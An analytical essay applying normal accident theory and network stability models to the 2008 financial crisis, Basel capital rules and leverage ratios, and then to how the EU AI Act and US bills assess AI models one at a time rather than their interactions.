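No American regulator could see the whole financial system. Banks, securities firms and insurers had different supervisors, and a diversified company could choose among some of them. AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had almost no expertise in credit derivatives, by acquiring a small savings bank. According to a study for the UK Government, even perfect knowledge of the parts might not be enough to predict how the financial system as a whole will behave.

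### May's condition for a stable network

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large system made of stable parts will itself be stable. His model has *S* members resting in balance, which could be species in a food web. If something disturbs one member while it is alone, it returns to balance at a rate of 1. May then connected the members at random. *C* is the probability that one member affects another, and *s* is the typical strength of an effect, which may be positive or negative. A large network almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

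s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left-hand side is greater than 1. *SC* is roughly the number of others that affect each member. Their random pushes partly cancel, so their combined force grows with the square root of their number.

With 100 members and a typical strength of 0.3, a *C* of 0.1 gives 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the network is stable. Doubling *C* to 0.2 gives 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, and the network is unstable. The boundary lies just above a *C* of 0.11. At the lower value of *C*, raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.32 would also make the network unstable, but a map of the links would not show the change.

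The arrangement of the links matters too. May discussed computer trials in which networks of 12 species were almost never stable when any species could affect any other. When the experimenters grouped about the same number of links into three separate blocks of four species, 35 per cent of the networks were stable. Simon's nearly decomposable systems have the same advantage.

May's result depends on the strong assumptions that the links are random, every member recovers at the same rate when alone, and the disturbance is small. Ecologists have disputed how well this fits nature. Jacquet (2016) points out that highly complex ecosystems, such as tropical forests and coral reefs, are common. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended the calculation and found that the limit depends on the type of interaction, so a web of predators and prey has a different limit from a random one.

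Banks fit the assumptions even less well. They choose their partners, and a few are enormous. By 2005, the ten largest American commercial banks held 55 per cent of the industry's assets, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Lehman's failure was also a large disturbance. Nobody can therefore use May's formula to calculate from banks' data how close a crisis is. The formula does show that adding links between sound parts doesn't necessarily make the whole sounder.

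### Links that absorb losses and links that spread them

In 2011, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England joined May in applying these ideas to finance. Their paper, *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, argues that firms had designed new instruments to improve their own returns at seemingly minimal risk, while almost nobody considered the effect on the system. It borrows from models of epidemics as well as food webs. A failing bank can harm others by defaulting on its loans from them, selling assets that they also own, or frightening lenders into hoarding cash.

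The economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia had modelled the first two of these in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010). In their model, each bank lends to several others in a random network. When one fails, its lenders lose what it owed them. Any lender whose losses exceed its capital fails too, and the process repeats.

A small example shows why links between banks have two opposite effects. Suppose there are 21 banks, each with capital of 4.5 and total loans of 20 to other banks. In one arrangement, every bank lends 1 to each of the other 20. In the other, the banks form seven separate groups of three, and each bank lends 10 to each of its two partners. Assume that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank, and that the first failures in the second arrangement all occur in different groups.

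| Banks that fail at the start | Total failures, all banks linked | Total failures, groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 21 | 15 |

When all the banks are linked, each survivor loses only 1 when another bank fails, so it can withstand four failures. A fifth brings its losses to 5, which is more than its capital, and all the remaining banks fail. Dividing the banks into small groups makes a single failure more damaging but prevents a total collapse.

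Gai and Kapadia found the same pattern in larger simulated networks. Highly connected systems rarely suffered a cascade, but when one occurred it could bring down almost every bank. A long quiet period is therefore poor evidence that such a system is safe, because the links that help banks absorb ordinary losses also spread exceptional ones.

These models assume that banks react mechanically. Real bankers can withdraw loans before a borrower fails, which may protect their own bank but hasten the failure. Governments can also intervene, as they did in 2008. Haldane and May call their models "deliberately simplified". In lecture slides, May suggests that a central clearing house, which stands between the two sides of each trade, could insulate traders from one another's defaults. He concedes that this leaves some problems unresolved, one of which is that many firms would then depend on the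 clearing house.

### Bookstaber's warning

Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at several Wall Street firms, applied Perrow's ideas to markets before the crisis, in a book published in spring 2007. *A Demon of Our Own Design* argued that financial innovation had made markets complex and that borrowing had made them tightly coupled. Naked Capitalism's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2015) explains that by tight coupling he meant that events follow in a sequence nobody can interrupt.

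One of Bookstaber's main examples was 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by 22.6 per cent. Many investors had adopted "portfolio insurance", a strategy that aimed to limit losses by selling as prices fell. It could protect one investor, but when many used it at once, their sell orders arrived faster than buyers could respond.

A few months after the book appeared, something similar happened to hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) suggests that one or more large funds had to sell, perhaps to raise cash. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, and those funds sold as well. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30 per cent in a week. The trouble apparently began outside the share market, so this may be a second case of losses reaching firms that held no mortgages.

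Khandani and Lo had to infer this from simulated trading because the funds' records were secret, and they call their explanation speculative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. If so, this episode resembles a normal accident more than the crisis as a whole does.

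### The dispute in *Markets on Trial*

*Markets on Trial* (2010), a collection of essays edited by Michael Lounsbury and Paul Hirsch, has a section on whether the crisis was a normal accident. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, say it had the characteristics of one. The component failure was unusually high mortgage defaults, which set off interactions that bankers and officials were poorly equipped to control. Guillén and Suárez agree, and trace the complexity partly to huge firms whose specialised divisions worked far from head office, and the tight coupling to high borrowing and custom-made contracts that were hard to sell. They believe the system might have survived the fall in house prices if it had been less tightly coupled, however complex it was.

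The single component failure that Palmer and Maher describe does not quite fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident, which requires several failures to interact. Failures of credit ratings, insurance and funding could count as the others, but they all stemmed largely from bad mortgages. Palmer and Maher also discuss wrongdoing, so their account is less purely structural than its title suggests.

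Perrow denied that the crisis was a normal accident, although he accepted that finance was complex and tightly coupled. He told Harford that its complexity "exceeds the complexity of any nuclear plant I ever studied". But in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he argues that the cause was "behavior by key agents" who knew the risks they were imposing on their firms, clients and society. In his view, they had promoted deregulation for personal gain, and the system's structure merely made deception easier and the damage wider. He had been milder in a talk a few months earlier, *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks*, where he called structural and cultural explanations "valuable but incomplete".

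Perrow later wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that bankers had ignored warnings from their firms' own risk assessors, government agencies, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of articles. He also noted that Goldman Sachs bet against loans it was selling to clients. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission likewise concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Its chief example was the Federal Reserve, which could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not.

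The same Commission also found a great deal of ignorance among executives and officials. Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how many supposedly "super-safe" mortgage securities the firm held, and AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of its swaps. Officials believed that banks had spread their risks widely, but the banks had concentrated them. In June 2007, Federal Reserve officials judged that two failing Bear Stearns funds were "relatively unique", although many others had similar investments.

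Perrow is more convincing about how the danger built up than about how it spread. Someone who knew that lenders were making bad loans did not necessarily know that Lehman's failure would stop a manufacturer from borrowing. Normal accident theory better explains the confusion of September 2008, but it is no excuse for the earlier decisions to make the loans and hold so little capital. Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, regards financial markets as complex and not merely complicated, which is compatible with either view of the bankers' motives.

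### What evidence would separate the two readings?

Testimony given after the crisis is weak evidence of what executives foresaw, because an executive under investigation may find it safer to admit ignorance than greed. Messages and risk reports written before August 2007 would be better evidence. Documents that mention only bad loans would show recklessness, but documents would have to mention runs, forced sales or the failure of insurers to show that leaders foresaw the crisis itself.

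Perrow's argument that the elite knew also depends on the knowledge having reached the top of each firm. Schwarcz describes how banks rewarded analysts for profits that looked safe on a measure called value at risk, which typically ignored any loss with less than a 1 per cent chance of happening. Analysts responded by choosing securities that rarely lost money but could lose enormous amounts. They understood this, but did not always make it clear to senior managers.

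A warning could also reach the right person and still have no effect. Harford recounts that AIG's chief executive gave Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a note on how badly AIG's failure would hurt the banks. Geithner was preoccupied with Lehman and filed the note after barely a glance. Five days later, the government realised it had to rescue AIG. As with the Davis-Besse memo, the information existed, but here there is no sign that anyone ignored it for gain.

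People's own investments offer another test, since anyone who expected a collapse in housing had good reason to sell property. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), the economists Cheng, Raina and Xiong examined the home purchases of mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. On average, these managers did not sell in time or buy more cautiously than other people, which suggests that they did not see the crash coming. This is evidence against Perrow's view for that group, but it does not show what chief executives knew.

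The size of the first losses supports the structural reading. Khandani and Lo cite an estimate by the economist Markus Brunnermeier that expected mortgage losses were about as large as the wealth lost when the American stock market falls by 2 or 3 per cent. Markets often absorb a fall of that size without a crisis, so bad loans alone cannot explain the damage. But people had chosen the borrowing that magnified the damage. A stronger test would compare firms with similar debts and connections but different conduct, to see whether the honest ones also failed.

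McCabe's study comes closest to such a comparison. Among funds for institutional investors, those that lost the most money in the 2008 run had already paid higher yields, had less stable investors or had riskier sponsors. Anyone with access to the data could have measured these signs beforehand, so the damage was partly predictable. But predicting which funds would suffer most once a run began is easier than predicting that Lehman's failure would start one.

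## Do simple or detailed rules suit a complex financial system?

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. In 2008, firms such as Lehman had so little capital that small losses could ruin them. Since 1988 the Basel Committee, a body of central bankers and supervisors from many countries, has set minimum standards for capital, and its rules have become far more detailed. Some regulators think the detail is a mistake because it treats finance as complicated rather than complex.

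### Risk weights and the leverage ratio

Under the first agreement, Basel I, a bank multiplied the value of each asset by a risk weight between zero and 100 per cent and added up the results. It then had to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of that total.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | £30 | 0% | £0 |
| Home loans | £50 | 50% | £25 |
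| Business loans | £20 | 100% | £20 |
| Total | £100 | | £45 |

The bank's risk-weighted ratio is 4 divided by 45, or 8.9 per cent, so it passes. The leverage ratio, which the Committee added in Basel III after the crisis, leaves out the weights. The bank's leverage ratio is 4 divided by 100, or 4 per cent, which is above the 3 per cent minimum.

If the bank sells £20 of bonds and lends the money to businesses, its risk-weighted assets rise to £65 and its risk-weighted ratio falls to 6.2 per cent, below the minimum. Its leverage ratio is still 4 per cent, so a regulator who looked only at leverage would not notice the extra risk.

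The risk weights can also be misleading. American rules adopted in 2001, and later Basel II, gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of only 20 per cent. If the original bank exchanged its home loans for such securities, its risk-weighted ratio would rise to 13.3 per cent, although it would still rely on homeowners to repay. A bank that held only these securities could own £250 of them with £4 of capital, and a 1.6 per cent fall in their value would wipe out that capital.

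The weights also don't reflect links between banks. Under Basel I, a £100 loan to a company required £8 of capital, but a loan of the same size to a bank in a developed country generally required only £1.60. The lower requirement may be reasonable for the lender if banks default less often than companies, but it also meant that banks could become dependent on one another while holding little capital against the loans between them.

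Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate some of their risks themselves. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formula for the capital required against business loans. Suppose a bank expects to lose 45 per cent of any loan that defaults, and the loan has two and a half years to run. If the borrower has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, a £100 loan requires about £7.40 of capital. At 0.25 per cent, it requires about £4. Banks could base the estimate on as little as five years of data, so a period with few defaults could nearly halve the requirement even if the underlying risk had not changed.

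### Haldane and Madouros's case against detail

The best-known argument for simpler rules is *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). Haldane, May's co-author, and Madouros, a colleague at the Bank of England, presented it to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They observe that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They argue that regulators also need rules of thumb, because nobody knows the odds of a financial crisis.

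They argue on statistical grounds that a formula with many adjustable numbers can fit past data closely by treating accidents of the sample as lasting patterns, and then predict badly. A large bank's models could contain several million such numbers. Banks typically estimated them from 20 to 30 years of data on loans and less than five years of data on markets, which covers barely one crisis cycle at best.

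They also document the growth of the rulebook. Basel I was 30 pages long and Basel II was 347. They give 616 pages for Basel III, including Basel II and an interim revision. In the United States, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 was 37 pages long and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was 848. By July 2012, regulators had added 8,843 pages of rules to Dodd-Frank, with only a third of the rulemaking done. Page counts are a crude measure because a long rule can be easy to follow, and the number of estimated quantities matters more to the argument.

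Haldane and Madouros then tested which measures had predicted bank failures. They began with about 100 banks worldwide that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference that was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

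The result was different for some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, and Haldane and Madouros suggest that some may have met it while buying riskier assets, which would make it less useful as a warning. Their other explanation is that risk weights may work better for banks whose business is easier to understand.

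To help decide between these explanations, they combined five standard indicators of a bank's health in one model, fitted it to random samples of the American banks, and used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 it beat that assumption, but a single indicator of liquid assets did better still. This is good evidence that elaborate models need a lot of data, but it does not show why the leverage ratio did badly in this group, because the indicator that beat the model measured liquid assets, not leverage.

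Aikman and colleagues point out a more serious limitation of the test on large banks, which is that the banks calculated their risk-weighted ratios under Basel I. The leverage ratio therefore outperformed a rule with only five weights, which Haldane and Madouros themselves say a bank could apply with "pad and pen". The result is evidence against those weights, but it cannot show how Basel II's millions of calculations would have performed.

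Haldane and Madouros cite Perrow (misnaming his book "Natural Accidents") for the claim that catastrophe is more likely in tightly coupled systems. But they test how well a formula predicts the failure of individual banks, not whether one bank's failure caused another's.

### What later studies found

Aikman and colleagues extended the work to 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed. For each indicator, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. The share of failed banks with a leverage ratio below 4.15 per cent was 40 percentage points higher than the share of survivors below that level. For the Basel I ratio at its best cut-off, the difference was 22 points. They chose the cut-offs with hindsight, so both indicators would probably do worse in a new crisis. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed extensive support from the authorities, had entered the crisis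 with a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent.

Another indicator, the amount of wholesale funding (money borrowed from markets and other financial firms), did as well as the leverage ratio on a bank's own accounts. In Perrow's terms, both indicators concern coupling. Capital is slack that absorbs losses, and a bank that relies on wholesale funding may have little time to react if those lenders pull out their money. A simple rule about either can therefore help even a regulator who cannot predict how trouble will start.

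The same study used simulations to compare Basel I with the internal models that Basel II allowed. The simulations drew on corporate default rates since 1920, and the models used the previous five years of data. For a typical portfolio, losses exceeded the capital that the models required ten times as often as the rules intended. Losses never exceeded the capital that Basel I's simple weights required, which was about 50% higher. For loans to companies with a low "B" credit rating, losses exceeded required capital less often under Basel I than under the models, even though Basel I required only two-thirds as much. The models did better on the riskiest loans, but they required two to three times as much capital as Basel I.

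Models that used about 20 years of data came close to their target. Adding a floor, which kept default estimates from falling below half the historical average, eliminated breaches for all but the riskiest loans. It also generally required less capital than Basel II's standard weights. In these simulations, a detailed model with a crude limit did better than the model alone. The simulations did not account for how banks might rearrange their assets to suit the rules.

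Other researchers found that the better measure depends on the circumstances. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked for signs that banks had manipulated their risk weights and compared the risk-weighted ratio with the leverage ratio as predictors of failure. Among banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high. They found little difference between the two for banks outside Basel II. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio worked better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

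Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) defend having several requirements by comparing them to a skier's coat, sunscreen and helmet, which protect against different dangers. This is a sound argument against abolishing risk weights altogether, although separate protections can also interfere with each other.

### How regulators score a bank's complexity

The Basel Committee requires the world's most important banks to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. Supervisors set it by scoring each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity (measured by three indicators), cross-border business, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. Haldane and Madouros say the surcharge was calibrated "with half an eye on the complexity and connectivity" of banks' balance sheets.

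| Indicator | What it mainly captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of privately traded derivatives | Volume of business | Who is on the other side, and whether the contracts cancel out |
| Assets without reliable market prices | Opacity | Whether other banks own similar assets |
| Securities that the bank may trade or sell, less the most liquid | How much it could dump on the market | Whether others would be selling the same things |

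None of these indicators measures interactive complexity. A bank with £1 trillion of standard interest-rate contracts with a single clearing house gets the same derivatives score as a bank with £1 trillion of custom-made contracts with 400 different firms. The third indicator comes closest, because it bears on forced sales, but it adds up one bank's holdings at a time. A regulator would have to compare several banks' holdings to see which sales would hurt other banks.

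The Basel score is also relative. Supervisors divide each bank's amount in each category by the total for a sample of large banks, so a bank with 6 per cent of the derivatives, 3 per cent of the hard-to-value assets and 3 per cent of the securities scores 4 per cent for complexity. If every bank doubled all three, the scores would not change. This makes sense for ranking banks, but the score cannot show whether the system as a whole is becoming more complex.

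Supervisors score interconnectedness separately, using a bank's lending to other financial firms, its borrowing from them and the securities it has issued. This score is closer to Perrow's concern, but it is also based on totals. In the earlier example of 21 banks, a bank's lending score would be the same whether it lent to all the others or only to two partners, even though failures spread very differently in the two cases.

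The scores are still useful for setting capital surcharges. The failure of a huge, opaque bank would probably do more damage than that of a small, plain one, and a surcharge gives such a bank more capital to absorb losses. American regulators also calculate a second score that counts reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which at least takes some account of coupling. To find unforeseen interactions, however, a regulator would need to know which firms are connected, and through what.

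### A regulator's speech about the Space Shuttle

Brian Johnson, acting deputy director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), accused financial regulators of confusing complex systems with complicated ones. He was speaking at a George Mason University symposium, in a speech the CFPB titled *Thoughts on the Future of Financial Services Regulation in the U.S*. Dodd Frank Update's *CFPB deputy director* (2019) reported the speech in April.

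Johnson's example of a complicated system was the Space Shuttle. It had a couple of million moving parts, but he said they responded predictably to the crew and the whole was "the sum of its parts". A stock market consists of millions of people who react to prices and to one another, and change their strategies as they learn. Rules that suit a machine will fail in a market, because the same action will not always have the same result there.

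Perrow classed space missions as complex, tightly coupled systems, and the shuttle's record supports him. Two of its 135 missions ended in disaster. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged the heat shield on its wing during launch. Nobody had designed the foam to interact with the wing, although NASA knew from earlier flights that foam could come loose.

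The mistake follows from Johnson's definition, which, like Ottino's, uses adaptation to decide whether a system is complex. Johnson adds in a footnote that complicated systems can fail. But he also says that the right rule can achieve the desired result in such a system, and regulators of reactors and airliners have learned that this is not true.

His diagnosis of bank regulation is better than his example. If regulators set the risk weight on mortgage securities too low, they encourage every bank to buy more of them, and the danger builds up at many banks at once. The mistaken weight then works like a common-cause failure. Banks acting on their own judgement might also have made mistakes, but they would have had less reason to make the same one.

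Johnson concluded that rules should be simple, narrow and "market-reinforcing", leaving most decisions to firms and consumers. Only part of this follows from the unpredictability of markets, which also means that nobody can be confident they will correct themselves. Johnson points out that ecosystems and human bodies regulate themselves, but both can fail. The case for narrow rules is even weaker. A rule aimed at one defect in one market may be easier to evaluate, as he says, but the 2008 crisis spread from one market to others.

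Haldane and Madouros accept the same diagnosis but want firmer intervention. They too prefer simple rules, but strict ones. They calculate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis. They also favour charging banks for complexity and consider strict limits on their size. Johnson suggested replacing risk weights with a simple leverage ratio, which could require more capital or less, depending on where it is set.

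Johnson's historical evidence is also inconclusive. He counted 263 banking crises in the 20th century, with no decline except in the 1940s and 1950s, and attributed that lull to recovery from the war. Many governments also tightly controlled banks and movements of money in those decades, which would be an argument for strict regulation. He concedes in a footnote that crises might have been worse without the rules.

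### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The opposing argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, held that a regulator's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. In the CFA Institute's *Simple or Complex* (2013), the investment professional Nitin Mehta uses this law of requisite variety against Haldane, arguing that finance will keep growing more complex and that its regulation will have to match it.

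The simplest form of the law assumes that, for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. If there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator needs 12 responses.

The argument depends on the assumption in the second sentence, which does not hold for capital. A bank with enough capital survives a loss of a given size whether the cause is bad mortgages, fraud or a war. Many disturbances then have the same outcome, so the regulator does not need a separate response to each. Ashby himself gave the tortoise's shell as an example of a passive defence that works against many kinds of blow. But a shell cannot withstand every blow, and capital alone does not stop a run by frightened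 lenders.

The law also concerns the responses available in a crisis, and their number need not match the number of rules written beforehand. No detailed rulebook had prescribed the rescue of the money market funds in 2008, for example. Haldane and Madouros want fewer but more experienced supervisors with more room for judgement, which would cut the number of rules while keeping a variety of responses. This depends on supervisors using their discretion, and many have never worked through a full crisis cycle.

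Mehta also draws on a theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that "every Good Regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Millions of estimates about individual loans do not model the financial system if they leave out who owes money to whom, who owns the same securities and who would sell first. Ashby's argument therefore supports detailed knowledge of those links much better than it supports ever finer risk weights.

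### The simplification proposals of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) endorsed a plan to simplify the EU's bank rules. The ECB's *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025) would merge several layers of extra capital, known as buffers, into two, one that authorities could release in bad times and one that would stay in place. It would also cut the leverage rules from four elements to two. Zawya described the aim as "fewer but not lower" requirements.

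Merging two buffers into one would make the rules easier to follow, but it would not solve another problem that the ECB report identifies. Suppose a bank has £100 of assets, which count as £30 after risk weighting. It needs £2.40 of capital to meet the 8 per cent minimum, and a buffer of 2.5 per cent adds 75p, for a total of £3.15. In a downturn the authorities release the buffer so that the bank can absorb losses and keep lending. But the leverage ratio still requires £3, so the bank can use only 15p of the 75p. The leverage ratio largely cancels the release of the buffer, even though each rule works as intended. The ECB suggests exploring a direct link between the risk-weighted and leverage rules, but warns that it would be hard to calibrate.

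The plan does more to address interactions between rules than interactions between banks. One recommendation would have the ECB's Governing Council assess how much capital the rules require overall, because no European authority now has that job. This could reveal overlapping or conflicting requirements, but knowing the total would not show which banks would fail together.

The political process has moved slowly. PYMNTS's *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations* (2026) reported in June that Europe's banking regulators had rejected the industry's calls for major changes to capital requirements. The European Commission presented its own reforms in July. Their three aims are simpler rules, a more integrated banking market and more competitive banks, according to International Banker's *Europe’s Banking Future* (2026). Wilkes (2026), in *EU’s plan to get competitive faces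 big legislative hurdles*, doubts that such a large and shapeless package can produce results quickly.

In the United States the main change is to the amount of capital banks must hold. The Federal Reserve was preparing in December 2026 to complete its version of Basel III, together with a new surcharge for the largest banks (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)). The version it proposed in March would lower large banks' requirements by about 5 per cent, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), whereas an earlier draft might have raised them by 20 per cent. Lower requirements leave the connections between banks in place and reduce the capital available to absorb losses. The best argument for lowering them is that costly rules push lending towards firms the rules don't cover, where supervisors see less.

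The G-Sib surcharge is a harder case. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that the Federal Reserve's reforms could narrow the gap. The second American score uses fixed multipliers instead of comparing banks with one another, so it can register growth across the whole system, which the Basel score misses, but it also rises with inflation. Adjusting it for inflation would be reasonable, but a deeper cut would weaken one of the few charges that depend on short-term funding.

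Rules could be simplified most for small banks. The ECB report cites British and American schemes that apply a single set of capital requirements to them. The British scheme, for small domestic deposit takers, keeps risk weights in a simpler form, while the American one lets community banks use a leverage ratio instead. banking.vision's *What is left for small banks from the anticipation of the liberating* reports that German supervisors proposed in August 2025 to largely replace small banks' risk weights with a single, much higher leverage ratio.

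There is a good practical reason for this, since compliance costs burden small firms most and few of them could endanger the system alone. But the studies of bank failures give more support to the opposite order of priority, because the leverage ratio was most useful for the largest banks and risk weights were more informative about small ones.

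## Do AI rules address interactions or single models?

AI rules mostly assess models one at a time, as supervisors do when they score banks. A model is the trained program that produces answers or decisions. Companies connect it to data, tools, other software, people and, increasingly, other models. The resulting system may not be complex in Perrow's sense, though many writers on AI accidents assume it is.

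### How scholars applied Perrow's theory to AI

The legal scholar Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria for normal accidents and that many may be even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. The argument relies mainly on AI systems being opaque, suffering common-mode failures, and acting too fast for people to stop them.

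Opacity is the best supported of these. Engineers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular result, which matches Perrow's "limited understanding of the process". Maas adds that operators may not recognise a near miss in such a system, so they cannot learn from it. But opacity within one model is not an interaction. A model that inexplicably misreads a scan is a failed component, like a pump that breaks for unknown reasons.

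Maas's case for common-mode failures is weaker. It rests on how hard it is to tell, after a failure, whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker caused it. That is a problem of diagnosis, whereas Perrow meant that several parts depend on one shared part. AI systems may well have such dependencies, for instance when many firms build on the same model, but Maas assumes they exist and doesn't measure them.

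Tight coupling depends on how people use a system. Maas's examples are high-speed trading, cyber operations and the battlefield, where a slow system loses to a faster rival. Software that advises on prison sentences is an exception, because courts act slowly enough for someone to notice errors. The same model could therefore be tightly coupled in one use and loosely coupled in another, and testing the model alone would not reveal how tightly coupled it would be in either.

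Maas also extends Perrow's warning about safeguards to monitoring software and automatic shutdowns. The evidence comes mostly from nuclear and military accidents. The closest case to AI is from 2003, when operators in the Gulf trusted partly automated Patriot missile batteries too readily and the batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

Later writers relied less on Perrow. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drew seven lessons for AI from system safety, the field in which Leveson works. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, used Perrow's theory for one part of a larger scheme. Chin asks separately whether a danger comes from one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools) or several, and whether it follows a linear path, and recommends methods such as STPA for nonlinear paths. This separation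 helps because many agents can fail in a predictable way, and a single agent can set off a chain of events that nobody expected.

### Benchmarks and risk formulas

The "AUC" in *Unsafe at any AUC* stands for "area under the curve", a score for how well a model separates two groups, such as patients who will and will not need extra care. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Kroll and colleagues argue that developers mistake such scores, and benchmarks with names like "safety" or "alignment", for measures of the whole system's safety. They accept that these tests are necessary, but the tests measure only one component of the system.

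A clear AI example is a model that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and it could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

The example shows that a harmful system can score well, but it doesn't show interactive complexity. The developers chose the wrong quantity to predict, and someone could have checked that choice beforehand. The case against benchmarks therefore holds even if Perrow was wrong about AI.

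Methods for evaluating the risk of AI-enabled systems usually list accident scenarios and give each a likelihood and a set of consequences. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed these methods in *The Missing Variable* and found none whose formula represented interactions between people, technology and organisations. They propose adjusting the calculated risk by a factor between 0 and 2, which rises above 1 when the operators, the AI and the organisation are poorly matched.

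Their case study is a ship-fuelling system in which an AI program predicts whether leaking hydrogen will become flammable within 200 seconds. If engineers add a monitor for the program, the standard formula typically shows a lower risk, although the operators now have another device to understand. The proposed factor would at least prompt someone to consider the operators. But if it works as a multiplier, it can at most double the calculated risk, whereas in the earlier example a shared cause made the loss of two backup pumps about a hundred times more likely. It also adjusts only the listed scenarios, so the calculation still omits any accident that nobody listed.

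### What the EU's AI Act measures

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses the term for large-scale harm that stems from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread through the products built on it, whereas in finance it refers to trouble that impairs the system as a whole.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of adjustable parameters in the model times the number of text fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 1.08 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

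Training computation is easy to check and is a rough guide to what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how models are connected. The figure is the same whether a developer runs one copy or a million, and whether the copies work separately or give one another instructions. A company could also connect many smaller models that each fall below the threshold.

The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its business users. These grounds come closer to Perrow's concerns, because tools create connections and a fault in a widely used model can cause failures for many users at once. However, as with the Basel indicators for banks, a count of users does not show which users depend on one another.

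Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. According to Chin, it lists four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and treats "compounding or cascading" effects as a reason for concern. The code also includes a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. It therefore covers interactions, though each developer assesses them starting from its own model.

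The EU AI Act addresses interactions most directly in its rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires suppliers to monitor their products after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

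### What the American laws and bills would examine

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's plan for finding and limiting the dangers of its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish one.

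Congress had three broader proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

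| Measure | What it examines | Does it reach interactions between deployed systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold (EU) | The training of one model | No |
| Designation on other grounds (EU) | One model's abilities, tools and users | Indirectly |
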